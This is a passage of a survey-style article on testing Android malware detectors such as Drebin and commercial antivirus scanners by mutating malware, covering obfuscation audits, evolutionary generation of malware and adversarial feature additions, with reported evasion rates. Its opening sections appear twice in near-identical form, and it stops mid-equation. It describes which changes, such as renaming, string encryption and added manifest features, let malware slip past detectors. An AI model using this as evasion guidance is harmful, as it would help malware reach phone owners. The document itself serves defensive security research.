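# Testing Android malware detectors with mutated programs, and what evasion shows about their brittleness

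## Android apps, learned malware detectors and program mutation

Android malware is software that works against the owner of the phone it runs on. It may send text messages to premium-rate numbers, copy private data to a remote server or take full control of the device. New apps appear far faster than analysts can inspect them, so since the early 2010s researchers have trained classifiers, or detectors, to tell malicious apps from benign ones. A detector learns from many thousands of labelled apps and then labels apps outside that set.

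Researchers can test a detector by taking malware it already recognises, automatically changing the program in a way meant to preserve its behaviour, and running the detector again. The change is called a mutation and the altered program a mutant. Researchers call a detector brittle when a small mutation produces a large change in its verdict. The value of such a finding depends on which features of an app the detector uses and how carefully the tester checked the mutants.

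### What a detector reads in an app

Android apps reach phones as APK files, which are ZIP archives. Most of what a detector uses comes from the manifest and the bytecode inside the archive.

The manifest is a file in which the developer declares the app's name and version, the hardware it needs, the permissions it requests (to send text messages, for example) and its components. The components are activities, which are roughly the app's screens, background services, content providers that share data, and broadcast receivers that wait for events. Android announces an event with an intent, a small message that it passes within an app or between apps. To start working as soon as the phone has booted, an app lists the matching intent in its manifest.

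Developers write Android apps in Java or Kotlin, and a compiler turns the source code into bytecode, the instructions that Android's runtime executes. A disassembler can convert the bytecode into a readable listing that shows the program's text strings and its API calls, which are calls to functions that the operating system provides. An APK also contains images, layouts, the developer's certificate and sometimes libraries compiled for one type of processor.

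A static feature is a property that software can read from these files without running the app. Dynamic analysis runs the app and observes what it does, which is closer to what one wants to know but takes much longer. In *Drebin*, Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) chose static features because they wanted a detector that could work on the phone itself. Their detector, also called Drebin, took 10 seconds per app on average on the mobile devices they tried and 0.75 seconds on a desktop computer. Static features miss code that an app downloads or decrypts only while running. Drebin does record the API calls that load or decrypt such code, so it can detect that an app is hiding something, but not what.

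Drebin collects eight groups of features, four from the manifest and four from the bytecode.

| Feature group | Read from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | Manifest | GPS, camera, touchscreen |
| Requested permissions | Manifest | Permission to send text messages |
| App components | Manifest | Names of activities, services, providers, receivers |
| Filtered intents | Manifest | The message that the phone has finished booting |
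| Restricted API calls | Bytecode | Calls that Android guards with a permission |
| Used permissions | Bytecode | Permissions that those guarded calls require |
| Suspicious API calls | Bytecode | Reading the device's identity number, running external commands |
| Network addresses | Bytecode | IP addresses, host names, web addresses |

These groups differ greatly in how closely they reflect an app's behaviour. An app that sends text messages through the usual system function must contain the call to that function, but its developer can give a background service any name. Arp and colleagues included component names because variants of the DroidKungFu malware family share the names of particular services. Such a name is a good clue as long as the malware's developers don't change it.

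### From an app to a row of zeros and ones

Drebin represents each app as a vector of numbers that a learning algorithm can use. It treats every feature as a string of text, adds a prefix to mark the feature's group, and gives each distinct string its own position in the vector. In the 2014 experiments the vector had about 545,000 positions. A position holds 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if it doesn't. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, a later paper on defending Drebin, writes this as a function $\Phi$ that maps an APK $z$ to a vector $x = \Phi(z)$ in $\{0,1\}^d$, where $d$ is the number of positions.

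## Android apps, learned malware detectors and program mutation

Android malware is software that works against the owner of the phone it runs on. It may send text messages to premium-rate numbers, copy private data to a remote server or take full control of the device. New apps appear far faster than analysts can inspect them, so since the early 2010s researchers have trained classifiers, called detectors, to tell malicious apps from benign ones. A detector learns from many thousands of labelled apps and then classifies others.

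Testers can examine a detector by taking malware it already recognises, automatically changing the program in a way meant to preserve its behaviour, and running the detector again. The change is called a mutation, and the changed program is called a mutant. Researchers call a detector brittle when a small mutation causes a large change in its verdict. How informative this result is depends on which features of an app the detector uses and how carefully the tester checked the mutants.

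### What a detector reads in an app

Android apps come as APK files, which are ZIP archives. Most of what a malware detector uses comes from the archive's manifest and bytecode.

The manifest is a file in which the developer declares the app's name and version, the hardware it needs, the permissions it requests (to send text messages, say) and its components. The components are activities (roughly, the app's screens), background services, content providers that share data, and broadcast receivers that wait for events. Receivers are notified of an event by an intent, a small message that Android passes within an app or between apps. An app that must start working as soon as the phone has booted lists the matching intent in its manifest.

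Developers write Android apps in Java or Kotlin, and a compiler turns their code into bytecode, the instructions that Android's runtime executes. A disassembler can turn the bytecode into a readable listing, which shows the program's text strings and its API calls (calls to functions that the operating system provides). An APK also contains images, layouts, the developer's certificate and sometimes libraries compiled for a specific type of processor.

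A static feature is a property that software can read from these files without running the app. Dynamic analysis runs the app and records what it does, which is closer to what an analyst wants to know but takes much longer. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) uses static features so that its detector, also called Drebin, can work on the phone itself. The detector needed 10 seconds per app on average on the mobile devices tested and 0.75 seconds on a desktop computer. Static features can't capture code that an app downloads or decrypts only while running. Drebin does record the API calls that load or decrypt such code, so it can detect that an app is hiding something, but not what it is hiding.

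Drebin collects eight groups of features, four from the manifest and four from the bytecode.

| Feature group | Read from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | Manifest | GPS, camera, touchscreen |
| Requested permissions | Manifest | Permission to send text messages |
| App components | Manifest | Names of activities, services, providers, receivers |
| Filtered intents | Manifest | The message that the phone has finished booting |
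| Restricted API calls | Bytecode | Calls that Android guards with a permission |
| Used permissions | Bytecode | Permissions that those guarded calls require |
| Suspicious API calls | Bytecode | Reading the device's identity number, running external commands |
| Network addresses | Bytecode | IP addresses, host names, web addresses |

These groups differ greatly in how closely they reflect an app's behaviour. An app that sends text messages through the usual system function must somehow call that function, but its developer can give a background service any name. Arp and colleagues included component names because several variants of the DroidKungFu malware family share the names of particular services, so a name is a good clue until the malware's developers change it.

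### From an app to a row of zeros and ones

A learning algorithm works on numbers, so Drebin turns each app into a vector. It treats every feature as a string of text, adds a prefix to mark its group, and gives every distinct string its own position in the vector. In the 2014 experiments the vector had about 545,000 positions. A position holds 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if it doesn't. An app that sends premium text messages would have a 1 for the permission to send them, a 1 for the telephony hardware, and perhaps a 0 for the permission to delete other apps. In the notation of *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a later paper on hardening Drebin, a function $\Phi$ maps an APK $z$ to a vector $x = \Phi(z)$ in $\{0,1\}^d$, where $d$ is the number of positions.

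The vector records only which features are present, not how often a call occurs, in what order the instructions run, or whether they ever run. Arp and colleagues could therefore claim that reordering the code or inserting junk instructions does not affect Drebin, because the same strings are still there. Quite different programs can also share one vector, and nobody can reliably work back from a vector to an app.

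In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) built a theory around the gap between changing an app's feature vector and changing the app itself. In a feature-space test, the tester changes entries in the vector directly, with no guarantee that any working app corresponds to the result. In a problem-space test, the tester edits the program and extracts the features again.

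The list of positions comes entirely from the training apps, as *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) states explicitly. A string that no training app contained has no position, so it cannot affect the verdict. Suppose Drebin has learned to associate a service's name with malware, and the malware's developer changes it to a name that no training app contained. The 1 at the old name's position becomes a 0, and the new name does not add a 1 anywhere else.

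### Weights, score and threshold

Drebin's classifier is linear. Training gives every feature $s$ a weight $w_s$, and the score of an app is the sum of the weights of the features it contains:

$$f(x) = \sum_{s \in x} w_s$$

Drebin labels an app malicious if its score is above a threshold $t$, and benign otherwise. *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (2018) expresses this rule as $w^\top x + b \geq 0$, where a constant $b$, the bias, replaces the threshold. The weights come from a linear support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin between malicious and benign training vectors. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed malware.

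Arp and colleagues listed the five features that contributed most to detection in each of four malware families, averaged over the members of each family. For FakeInstaller, which hides in copies of popular apps and sends costly text messages, the top five fit what the malware does. They include the call that sends a message (1.12), the permission to send one (0.84) and the telephony hardware (0.57). For DroidKungFu, which tries to gain full control of the phone, the largest contribution (2.02) comes from an intent called SIG_STR that triggers its background service, ahead of the command for gaining control (1.30). For GoldDream, the second-largest contribution (0.93) comes from the host name of one server, but the malware would steal the same data if it sent them to another address. So even in the original paper, where the explanations looked sensible, part of the detection score came from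 details that the malware could lose without behaving differently.

In a linear sum, each feature contributes the same amount whatever else the app contains. If a hypothetical app scores 1.2 above the threshold, removing a feature with a weight of 0.7 and adding one with a weight of −0.6 puts it 0.1 below, and the detector labels it benign. The number of such changes a tester needs depends on how unevenly training has spread the weights, which is why Sec-SVM, a version of the classifier, caps them.

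### What Drebin achieved in 2014

The training data came from 131,611 apps that Arp and colleagues collected between August 2010 and October 2012. Of these, 96,150 came from Google's own store and the rest from Chinese and Russian markets, websites, malware forums and security blogs. The researchers sent every app to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus scanners on a file, and labeled an app malicious if at least two of ten chosen scanners flagged it. After removing adware, which they considered neither clearly malicious nor clearly benign, they had 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones.

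They split this set at random, two thirds for training and one third for testing, and averaged the results of ten such splits. Drebin detected 93.9% of the malware while raising a false alarm on 1% of the benign apps. Earlier static methods that relied on permissions detected 10% to 50% at the same false-alarm rate. Only one of the ten scanners detected more than Drebin, with 96.4%, though the scanners raised fewer false alarms (0.3% at most). Drebin's false-alarm rate may be low enough for a phone, since the average American phone held 41 apps in 2012 and would have about 0.4 false alarms. But a market that screens 100,000 benign apps would have a thousand false alarms to sort out by hand.

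There are two reasons to read the 93.9% with some care. The labels came from scanners, so malware flagged by fewer than two of the ten was labelled benign. The random split also put members of the same malware family in both the training and test data. When the researchers withheld a family from training, Drebin had trouble detecting it; when they put ten of its samples back, average detection rose by more than 25 percent. They explained that members of a family are often the same repackaged app with slight modifications. The 93.9% therefore largely measures how well Drebin recognises relatives of known malware. A mutant is about the closest relative a sample can have, so one would expect a detector with this rate to detect mutants fairly well.

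Arp and colleagues did not expect it to cope with all of them. They noted that renaming activities and other components could spoil useful features, and that an attacker might lower a malicious app's score by adding benign features to it. They proposed cleaning the training data and retraining often, which they thought would limit the damage, but none of their three experiments measured that damage.

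*Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) reports that Drebin's classifier, retrained on features from recent apps, remained competitive, though less accurate than models built on API calls. Training took a great deal of computation because 600,000 features remained even after the researchers dropped every feature that occurred in only one app. Pierazzi and colleagues chose Drebin as their target on the grounds that, with frequent retraining, it still performed as well as the best detectors.

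### Mutation, from testing tests to testing detectors

Program mutation began as a way to check whether a test suite would catch faults in a program. Richard Lipton proposed it as a student in 1971 and published it with Richard DeMillo and Fred Sayward in 1978. A tool takes a program that passes its tests, makes copies called mutants, each with one small, deliberate fault, and runs the tests on each mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

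Suppose a program does one thing when conditions *a* and *b* both hold and another thing otherwise, and the tool replaces the "and" with "or". A test in which both conditions hold gives the same result on the original and the mutant, so it cannot distinguish them. A test in which only *a* holds kills the mutant, provided the difference reaches an output that the test checks. Surviving mutants point to weaknesses in the test suite, except when the change doesn't affect what the program does, for example because it is in code that never runs. No test can kill these equivalent mutants, and finding and removing them is one of the main obstacles to using the method in practice.

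For malware research, the useful mutants are the equivalent ones, which behave the same as the original program. Mutation testing normally checks whether a test suite detects changed behaviour, but here the mutant is the input to a malware detector, whose verdict should stay the same because the behaviour has. This resembles metamorphic testing, which programmers use when they don't know the right answer for a given input but do know how the answers for two inputs should relate. For example, the sine of π − *x* must equal the sine of *x*. Likewise, an app and its equivalent mutant should get the same label, so the tester can reuse the original's label instead of asking an expert to judge every mutant.

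Researchers were testing malware detectors with rewritten programs before Android phones existed. Christodorescu and Jha described the approach in *Testing Malware Detectors* (2004), a software-testing conference paper on worms and viruses. They complained that hardly any techniques existed for evaluating virus scanners, and generated test cases by obfuscation, which means rewriting code to make it harder to analyse without changing its behaviour. They tested three widely used commercial scanners and, according to the abstract, found their resilience "very poor". Those scanners matched files against signatures, short patterns typical of a known piece of malware, so it is not surprising that rewriting the code can break the match. A learned detector is supposed to generalise, so we can learn more by running the same test on it.

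### Evasion rate and the tester's access

The usual measure is the evasion rate, which is the share of samples detected before mutation that the detector labels benign afterwards. If a detector caught 900 samples and misses 450 of them after mutation, the evasion rate is 50%. The rate means little unless we also know what resources the tester had, because a tester who makes one random mutant per sample will get a lower rate than one who makes a thousand and keeps the one the detector scores as least malicious.

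Access to the detector also matters. Biggio and Roli's survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) lists what a tester may know: the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A tester who knows all four has white-box access. With Drebin, such a tester can read the weight of every feature and calculate in advance how each change will affect the score.

A black-box tester can only submit apps and observe the detector's output. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates the cases by whether that output is a score or only a label. If the detector returns a score, the tester can keep each change that lowers it. If it returns only a label, most changes have no visible effect until one changes the label, so the tester has much less to guide the search. The number of queries is usually limited in both cases. A tester with suitable training data can also train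 a substitute detector, prepare mutants against it, and hope that they work on the real one.

Many experiments give the tester partial access to the detector. For these cases, the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) recommends stating exactly what the tester knows. Even a "zero knowledge" tester usually knows something about the detector. Under Pierazzi and colleagues' definition, the tester still knows what kind of features the detector extracts, for instance that it uses only static analysis.

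A high evasion rate with full access to a detector shows that a weakness exists, but showing that an outsider could find it requires a test in which the tester sees only the detector's labels. Pierazzi and colleagues gave their tester full access, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. That assumption is plausible for Drebin. Its developers designed it to run on the phone, so every user receives the trained model, and the app displays a score together with the features that contributed most.

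### What a flipped verdict implies

If a detector labels an app malicious and its mutant benign, even though the two behave identically, its verdict must depend on something other than behaviour. Nearly everything that researchers conclude from mutation experiments depends on this inference.

When a mutant with unchanged behaviour evades a detector, the verdict cannot have depended on behaviour alone, though behaviour may still have played a part. A mutant of FakeInstaller may keep all its message-sending features, at their full weight, and still drop below the threshold because of harmless strings the tester added elsewhere. Some sensitivity of this sort is hard to avoid with static features, since none of them is behaviour itself. The size and kind of the change are better evidence of brittleness. Pierazzi and colleagues recall a case in which researchers rewrote malicious PDF files and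 found that the presence of font objects had been critical to the detector's verdict, although fonts are no real evidence of harm.

The inference holds only if the mutant actually behaves like the original; intending it to is not enough. If the mutant crashes when opened, it steals nothing, and a detector that labels it benign has arguably made no mistake. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues count the original and the mutant as equivalent if they give the same result on every test in a suite. The claim of equivalence is then only as good as the suite, and Lipton and his colleagues invented mutation to find out whether a suite would catch a difference.

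The other requirement, which is easy to check, is that the detector recognised the original as malware. If it didn't, the mutation hasn't changed the verdict. Drebin missed about 6% of the malware in its own evaluation, so a tester who skipped this check would start with an apparent evasion rate of about 6% on unmodified files. For the permission-based methods in the same comparison, that rate would be between 50% and 90%.

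## Rewritten and bred malware against antivirus scanners, 2012 to 2021

Researchers first used mutated Android malware to test the commercial antivirus scanners that phone owners installed. Most of these scanners relied on signatures, such as a file's checksum, a run of bytes or a class name. Vendors keep their signatures secret, but a tester can learn something about them by changing one part of the malware at a time and noting which scanners stop recognising it.

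### Rewriting known samples

In 2012, Zheng, Lee and Lui automated this kind of test in *ADAM*. They collected 222 malware samples from 38 families and made 1,484 variants using seven kinds of change. Three of the changes only repackage the app, and the other four alter its code. In November 2011 they sent the originals and variants to VirusTotal, which then hosted more than forty antivirus products. They reported results for the ten that detected the most originals, so the baseline detection rate is higher than it would be across all the products.

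| Version of the sample | Average detection by the ten products |
|---|---|
| Original | 93.8% |
| Data realigned within the archive | 92.9% |
| Signed with a new key | 92.4% |
| Bytecode disassembled and reassembled | 82.3% |
| Useless methods added | 77.2% |
| Extra jumps added | 76.7% |
| Methods renamed | 55.0% |
| Text strings encrypted | 51.0% |

Taking the bytecode apart and putting it back together lowered the scanners' average detection rate from 93.8% to 82.3%, even though the program's logic stayed the same. When Zheng and colleagues compared the files, they found new checksums and offsets and a different order of entries in the lists of strings and methods. All four code changes also involve this step, so their effects should be measured from 82.3%. From that baseline, adding useless methods or extra jumps lowered detection by only five or six points, while renaming methods lowered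 it by 27 and encrypting strings by 31. After renaming, the weakest of the ten products detected 16% of the variants and the strongest 92%.

Even for string encryption, the average evasion rate is only about 46%, assuming that scanners that missed an original also missed its variant. Vendors also reacted quickly. The same ten products detected 61.7% of the reassembled variants in October 2011 and 20 percentage points more a month later. In February 2012 Zheng and colleagues obtained a newer engine from one vendor, whose product had detected about a fifth each of the renamed and string-encrypted variants in November. The new engine detected at least 93% of every kind of variant. They took this as a sign that products were becoming more robust. That may be right, but they reused the same variants, so an engine with new signatures for those files would have scored just as well.

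*ADAM* reports the share of variants that scanners still catch. In *Catch Me if You Can*, Rastogi, Chen and Jiang instead looked for the smallest change that would make a given product miss a given sample. Their system, DroidChameleon, sorts changes into three classes. The first, trivial changes, does not alter the code's instructions. The second, which includes renaming and string encoding, defeats simple matching but leaves the flow of data through the program visible to static analysis. The third hides the code, for example by encrypting the bytecode until the app runs.

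The testers took six samples, each from a different family, and ten products that recognised all six. For each of the 60 pairs, they started with trivial changes and moved on to heavier ones until the product missed the sample. Every product eventually missed every sample. No pair required more than two changes combined, and none required the third class of change. This result isn't comparable with the much better figures in *ADAM*, because here the testers could fit the changes to each product.

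Rastogi and colleagues inferred from the pattern of failures that at least 43% of the signatures used nothing from the code, and 90% needed no analysis of the bytecode beyond looking up names and strings. Only one of the ten products seemed to use the API calls an app makes. Another appeared to read only the manifest. To check this, they changed only the names in each sample's manifest, and the product missed all six samples.

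Rastogi and colleagues had run a similar test in February 2012, when repackaging or reassembling alone defeated 45% of the signatures. By February 2013 that share had fallen to 16%, because vendors had moved to matching names and strings. These percentages are rough because they come from only six samples, and the researchers said they did not mean them as statistical conclusions. They checked how the changes affected behaviour in only two malware samples. One of these no longer worked because its server had stopped responding, so they had to remove the contact with the server before they could observe the rest of its behaviour.

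Maiorca, Ariu and colleagues (2014), in *Stealth Attacks*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They used more than 1,200 samples from MalGenome, a research collection of malware that appeared in 2010 and 2011, and 237 from Contagio, a public archive. They produced seven rewritten versions of the whole set with a commercial obfuscation tool, and these formed the basis of the PRAGuard dataset. They installed 13 products on real phones, with signatures from February 2014, instead of using VirusTotal, because it runs desktop engines that may differ from the phone versions.

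Renaming alone no longer had much effect. The median product still detected nearly all the renamed samples, and about 90% of those in which every method call went through a run-time lookup by name. Encrypting the strings lowered the median detection rate by roughly 30 percentage points, and when this was combined with renaming, most products lost about half of their detections. When Maiorca and colleagues applied all their techniques at once, the median fell to about 30%. Many of the remaining detections occurred because scanners flagged extra files packed with the malware, such as ready-made exploits. Once the testers had encrypted those files as well, all but one of the products detected nothing.

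By that stage the mutants no longer closely resembled the originals. Encrypting the classes nearly tripled the size of an average app. When the researchers also encrypted the classes through which Android starts the app, detection fell to zero for every product, but the apps stopped working, so this was not evasion in any useful sense. Maiorca and colleagues also retested the six samples from Rastogi and colleagues against five products, and found that evasion generally took more extensive changes than it had in 2012 or 2013.

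In their most revealing experiment, Maiorca and colleagues wrote one harmless app and added to it the strings from each malware sample in turn, without any code that used them. Half of the products flagged at least 80% of the resulting apps and labelled them with the names of the malware that had supplied the strings. An evasion test can leave some doubt about whether the mutant still does harm, but these apps did none, so only the strings can have triggered the alarms. The researchers concluded that the products best at recognising rewritten malware relied on extremely weak logic. A low evasion rate is poor evidence that a scanner responds to behaviour, because the scanner may be matching a superficial detail that the tester left unchanged.

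### Why learned detectors looked more promising

Rastogi and colleagues wanted scanners to match the flow of data and control through a program, which none of the changes that had worked in their tests would disturb. Others favoured machine learning. Zheng and colleagues cited an earlier finding that a classifier trained on malicious behaviour withstood code changes better than signatures did. Babaagba, Tan and Hart gave the usual reason in *Nowhere Metamorphic Malware Can Hide* (2019): a signature recognises only specific versions of the code, whereas a learning algorithm can find relationships between the structure of many programs and their labels.

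Drebin's design partly supports this. Its vector ignores code order, the signing key and the names of ordinary methods, so most of the seven changes in *ADAM* should barely change its score. The exception is string encryption, which can hide network addresses. Renaming an app's components, which Rastogi and colleagues found effective, would also remove features that Drebin uses. Where Drebin gives such names and addresses high weights, as it did with GoldDream's server, it has much the same weakness as a handwritten signature. The finding that Zheng and colleagues cited provides little support here, because it concerned a classifier trained on behaviour.

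The three audits do not show how learned detectors respond to obfuscation, because none of them measured a detector known to have learned its rule from data. The researchers treated the products as signature matchers and inferred the details from the outside, so the results describe what those products matched from 2011 to 2014. From 2017 on, researchers ran obfuscated samples through learned detectors.

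### Evolutionary search and Mystique

An obfuscation audit tests a fixed list of changes. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because 20 changes that can each be present or absent give more than a million versions of a single sample. Evolutionary search explores these combinations without trying them all. It starts with a population of random candidates and gives each a fitness score. It then makes new candidates by mutation, a small random change to one parent, or by crossover, which mixes parts of two parents. Selection keeps the fitter candidates, and the cycle repeats. The tester needs a way to score candidates but does not need to know how the scanner works.

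Meng, Xue and colleagues, in *Mystique*, applied this to Android malware in 2016, though they bred new malware instead of rewriting old samples. They studied the 1,260 samples in MalGenome and separated out, by hand, 266 attack features and 14 evasion features. The attack features are pieces of a data theft: the event that starts it, the information it takes, the channel that sends the information out and the permissions it needs. The evasion features are ways of disguising the path of the data or the code. (A "feature" here is a building block of the app, not something a detector reads.)

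Mystique represents an app as a row of zeros and ones, with one position for each building block. Crossover exchanges parts of two rows, and mutation flips a position. In one example mutation replaces the theft of the phone's identity number with the theft of its location, and the system swaps the permission accordingly. For an app $x$, let $a_i(x)$ and $e_j(x)$ be 1 if it contains attack feature $i$ or evasion feature $j$, and let $D_k(x)$ be 1 if tool $k$ in a set $S$ detects it. The fitness has three parts:

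$$F_1(x)=\sum_i a_i(x),\qquad F_2(x)=\sum_j e_j(x),\qquad F_3(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S} D_k(x)$$

The search favours apps that have many attack features, have few evasion features and are detected by a small share of tools. Meng and colleagues kept these three measures separate instead of adding them into one score. One app beats another only if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one, and the search removes every app that another app beats.

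They generated more than 10,000 apps this way and used them to audit 57 antivirus engines on VirusTotal and nine academic tools, among them four learned detectors including Drebin. As a baseline they first ran the tools on known data-stealing malware from MalGenome. The antivirus engines detected 71.9% on average and the learned detectors about 99%. On the bred malware the engines did very badly, and all 57 together recognised only 18 of the generated samples. The learned detectors averaged between 20% and 42.5%, depending on the generation. (In their discussion Meng and colleagues put the figure below 9.5%, which does not agree with their own table of results.)

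Adding evasion features to the apps lowered the learned detectors' detection rates by at most five percentage points. The larger fall, from about 99% to 42.5% or less, happened before those features were added, because the malware was new to the detectors.

That finding is about generalisation and doesn't tell us much about brittleness. A bred app has no original that the detector once recognised, so no verdict has flipped. There are also two reasons to expect low detection rates however good the detectors are. First, the search selected apps partly for escaping detection tools. Second, the bred apps only stole data, while most Android malware of the period sat inside a copy of a real app. The bred apps may therefore have resembled neither the malware nor the benign apps in the training set. App stores rejected the bare apps because they had no normal function. After Meng and colleagues put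 the malicious code into real open-source apps, four stores accepted ten out of twelve.

The theft worked, at least in simple cases. The researchers built 30 apps, each to steal a different kind of information, ran them on a phone and received the stolen data on their server every time.

### Mutants bred for diversity

Babaagba and colleagues returned to rewriting known samples. They objected to an earlier evolutionary system, by Aydogan and Sen, that scored each mutant by how many of eight scanners it evaded. That score has only nine possible values, so most small changes don't affect it and the search gets little guidance. Babaagba and colleagues instead used 63 engines, and also scored how much each mutant differed from its parent in structure and behaviour. They wanted to produce varied training material for future detectors.

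To measure behaviour, they ran the app with simulated user input and counted how often it made each of 251 system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. If $u$ holds the counts for the original and $v$ those for the mutant, the behavioural similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the two apps make the calls in the same proportions. Structural similarity is the average of six measures on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of them compare the code as text, for instance by counting the edits needed to turn one version into the other. Two come from programs that detect plagiarised source code, and the last is based on how well the two versions compress together.

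A search that keeps only its fittest candidates tends to end with near copies of one mutant. In 2020, Babaagba, Tan and Hart avoided this in *Automatic Generation of Adversarial Metamorphic Malware Using MAP-Elites* with an algorithm that keeps the best candidate of every type. It divides the two similarity scales into 20 steps each, giving a grid of 400 cells, and a new mutant competes only with the mutant already in its cell. The algorithm could make only modest changes, such as adding junk code, adding jumps that don't alter the order of execution, and renaming variables. Starting from one sample of Dougalek, which steals personal information, ten runs filled 50 cells, compared with 12 for thirty runs of the ordinary evolutionary search. For a DroidKungFu sample, the figures were 44 and 14.

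Of the 63 engines, 60% detected the original Dougalek sample and 32% detected its median mutant. For DroidKungFu, detection fell from 35% to 20%. Among engines that detected the original, the median mutant evaded a little under half. The abstract's higher figure, that the mutants evade 64% to 72% of the engines, includes engines that had also missed the originals, which were 40% of the engines for Dougalek and 65% for DroidKungFu. Of the 37 engines that detected the original Dougalek, 9 detected every mutant and 12 detected none.

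Babaagba and colleagues plotted each mutant's detection rate against both similarities but did not report a correlation, so it is unclear whether the mutants that differed most in structure also evaded best. For Dougalek, the best and worst mutants from the grid search had detection rates of 28% and 33%, although the mutants were spread evenly along the range of each similarity. If those two figures cover the whole grid, structural distance can't have mattered much beyond the first changes. That would be consistent with signatures that stop matching once one particular string or byte pattern is gone, so that further rewriting gains nothing. This is only a guess, because it rests on one sample from each of two families.

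Junk code and new variable names should not change an app's behaviour, so a low behavioural similarity between a mutant and its original needs explaining. The counts used to measure behaviour may vary between runs of the same app. If they don't, the mutant behaves differently from the original, so it is not the equivalent program that a test of brittleness requires. Babaagba and colleagues checked that each mutant compiled and ran, but that check cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

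### DroidMorph and the level of the change

In *DroidMorph*, Alam, ul Abideen and Saleem (2021) compared changes to a program's classes, methods and method bodies. Their tool could rename classes and methods and alter the program's control flow and call structure. They report making 1,771 variants from 848 samples of seven malware families, though the counts in their breakdown add up to 1,708. They ran a random selection on a phone to check that the variants worked, and sent the set to 17 antivirus products through VirusTotal.

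Average detection was 51.4% for class-level changes, 58.8% for method-level changes, 54.1% for changes to method bodies and 52.9% for all three together. These averages are an unreliable basis for ranking the levels. The tool produced 807 variants at the method level but only 90 at the class level, where two of the seven families are missing. With 17 products, each one accounts for almost six points of the average, so a single product that recognised every method-level variant and no class-level variant explains most of the 7.4-point gap between those two levels.

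The averages also combine two groups of scanners with very different results. Nine of the 17 detected at least 83% of the variants at every level, and mostly all of them. Six detected nothing at any level. (Alam and colleagues give the number as eight, but two of those detected a few variants or more.) There are no results for the unmodified samples, so it is unclear whether the mutations defeated these six or they would have missed the originals too. The mutations made little difference to the other nine. Vendors had known these families for about ten years by then and had had plenty of time to collect variants.

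## How few feature changes flip a learned detector, 2016 to 2019

When a rewritten app evades a detector, the tester knows the changes were sufficient but not how many were necessary. From 2016 on, researchers looked for the smallest number of feature changes that would flip a learned detector's verdict. They mostly edited feature vectors instead of the apps themselves.

The method came from work on images, where researchers had found that they could make a neural network misclassify a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The entries in an app's vector can't be changed slightly, because each is 0 or 1, and the changes must preserve the app's behaviour rather than its appearance. A vector can't be run to check this, so the tester restricts which entries may change and hopes that an app changed in the same way would still work. Usually the tester may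 add features but not remove them, since an extra permission is less likely to break an app than a missing one.

Editing feature vectors is fast, so the tester can measure how detection falls with each further change. For example, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) tested 1,000 malware samples from Drebin's data at every limit from 0 to 30 added features.

### Twenty additions to the manifest

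Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, applied the method to Android. They knew of no public neural-network detector that used static features, so they trained their own on Drebin's 129,013 apps and 545,333 features. A neural network feeds the vector through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result only if it is positive. The effect of one feature can therefore depend on which others are present, unlike in Drebin's linear sum. One version of their standard network, with two layers of 200 units, missed 9.7% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 1.3%, slightly worse than Drebin, which missed 6.1% at a rate of 1%.

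The tester had full access to the network but could add at most 20 features, all from the manifest. Grosse and colleagues chose the manifest because adding a feature there takes a single line and, in their view, does not interfere with the app's code. They based the limit on the number of features that apps normally have. The average malicious app in the data has 62, and a quarter have 83 or more, so an average sample with 20 additions would not stand out. Twenty additions would increase the average malicious app's feature count by about a third, while changing only a tiny fraction of the 545,333 positions in the network's input.

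The search adds one feature at a time. For each manifest feature the app lacks, the tester calculates how steeply the network's estimated probability of "benign" would rise if that feature's entry in the input vector increased. The tester sets the entry with the steepest slope to 1, recalculates the slopes, and repeats until the verdict flips, the search reaches the limit, or no remaining addition would help.

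Grosse and colleagues tested 35 networks that differed in size and in the share of malware in their training batches. Depending on the network, adding an average of 10.5 to 17.8 features made 35% to 84% of the previously detected malware pass as benign. The version of the standard network described above had an evasion rate of 63%, with an average of 14.5 additions. (They give the lowest rate as 50%, but three networks in their results are below that.) A network with two layers of ten units had evasion rates of 56%, 70% and 84%, depending only on the mix of apps in its training batches, so little can be concluded from the differences between architectures.

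The search may not find the smallest set of changes. Because it always takes the best single step, it can miss two features that flip the verdict together when neither has a steep slope alone. The tester also couldn't change API calls or network addresses. The figures show how many additions were enough under these rules, and an unrestricted tester might need fewer.

Grosse and colleagues tried several ways of defending the network by giving it fewer features for a tester to alter, but this usually made it easier to fool. When they trained networks on manifest features alone, the evasion rate rose to as much as 99%, partly because the tester could now add any feature that the network used. Networks trained on the features most informative about the label, from manifest and code together, were mostly easier to fool as well. With up to 1,600 such features, the evasion rate was at least 70%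 and the average number of additions fell to about 12.5. Grosse and colleagues explained that each feature has more influence on the verdict when a network has few of them.

Distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that the first one produces instead of on plain labels, had some success. At best, it cut the evasion rate to 38.5%, but the new networks missed considerably more unaltered malware. An earlier team had used the same method on images to cut the rate to about 5%.

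### The least number of changes for a linear detector

For a linear detector, nobody needs to search, because the smallest number of changes follows from the weights. Let $s = f(x)$ be the amount by which a malicious app's score exceeds the threshold, and let no weight be larger than $k$ in size, so that $|w_j| \le k$ for every feature $j$. Adding or removing feature $j$ changes the score by exactly $|w_j|$, up or down. If $m$ features change and every change works in the tester's favour, the new score satisfies

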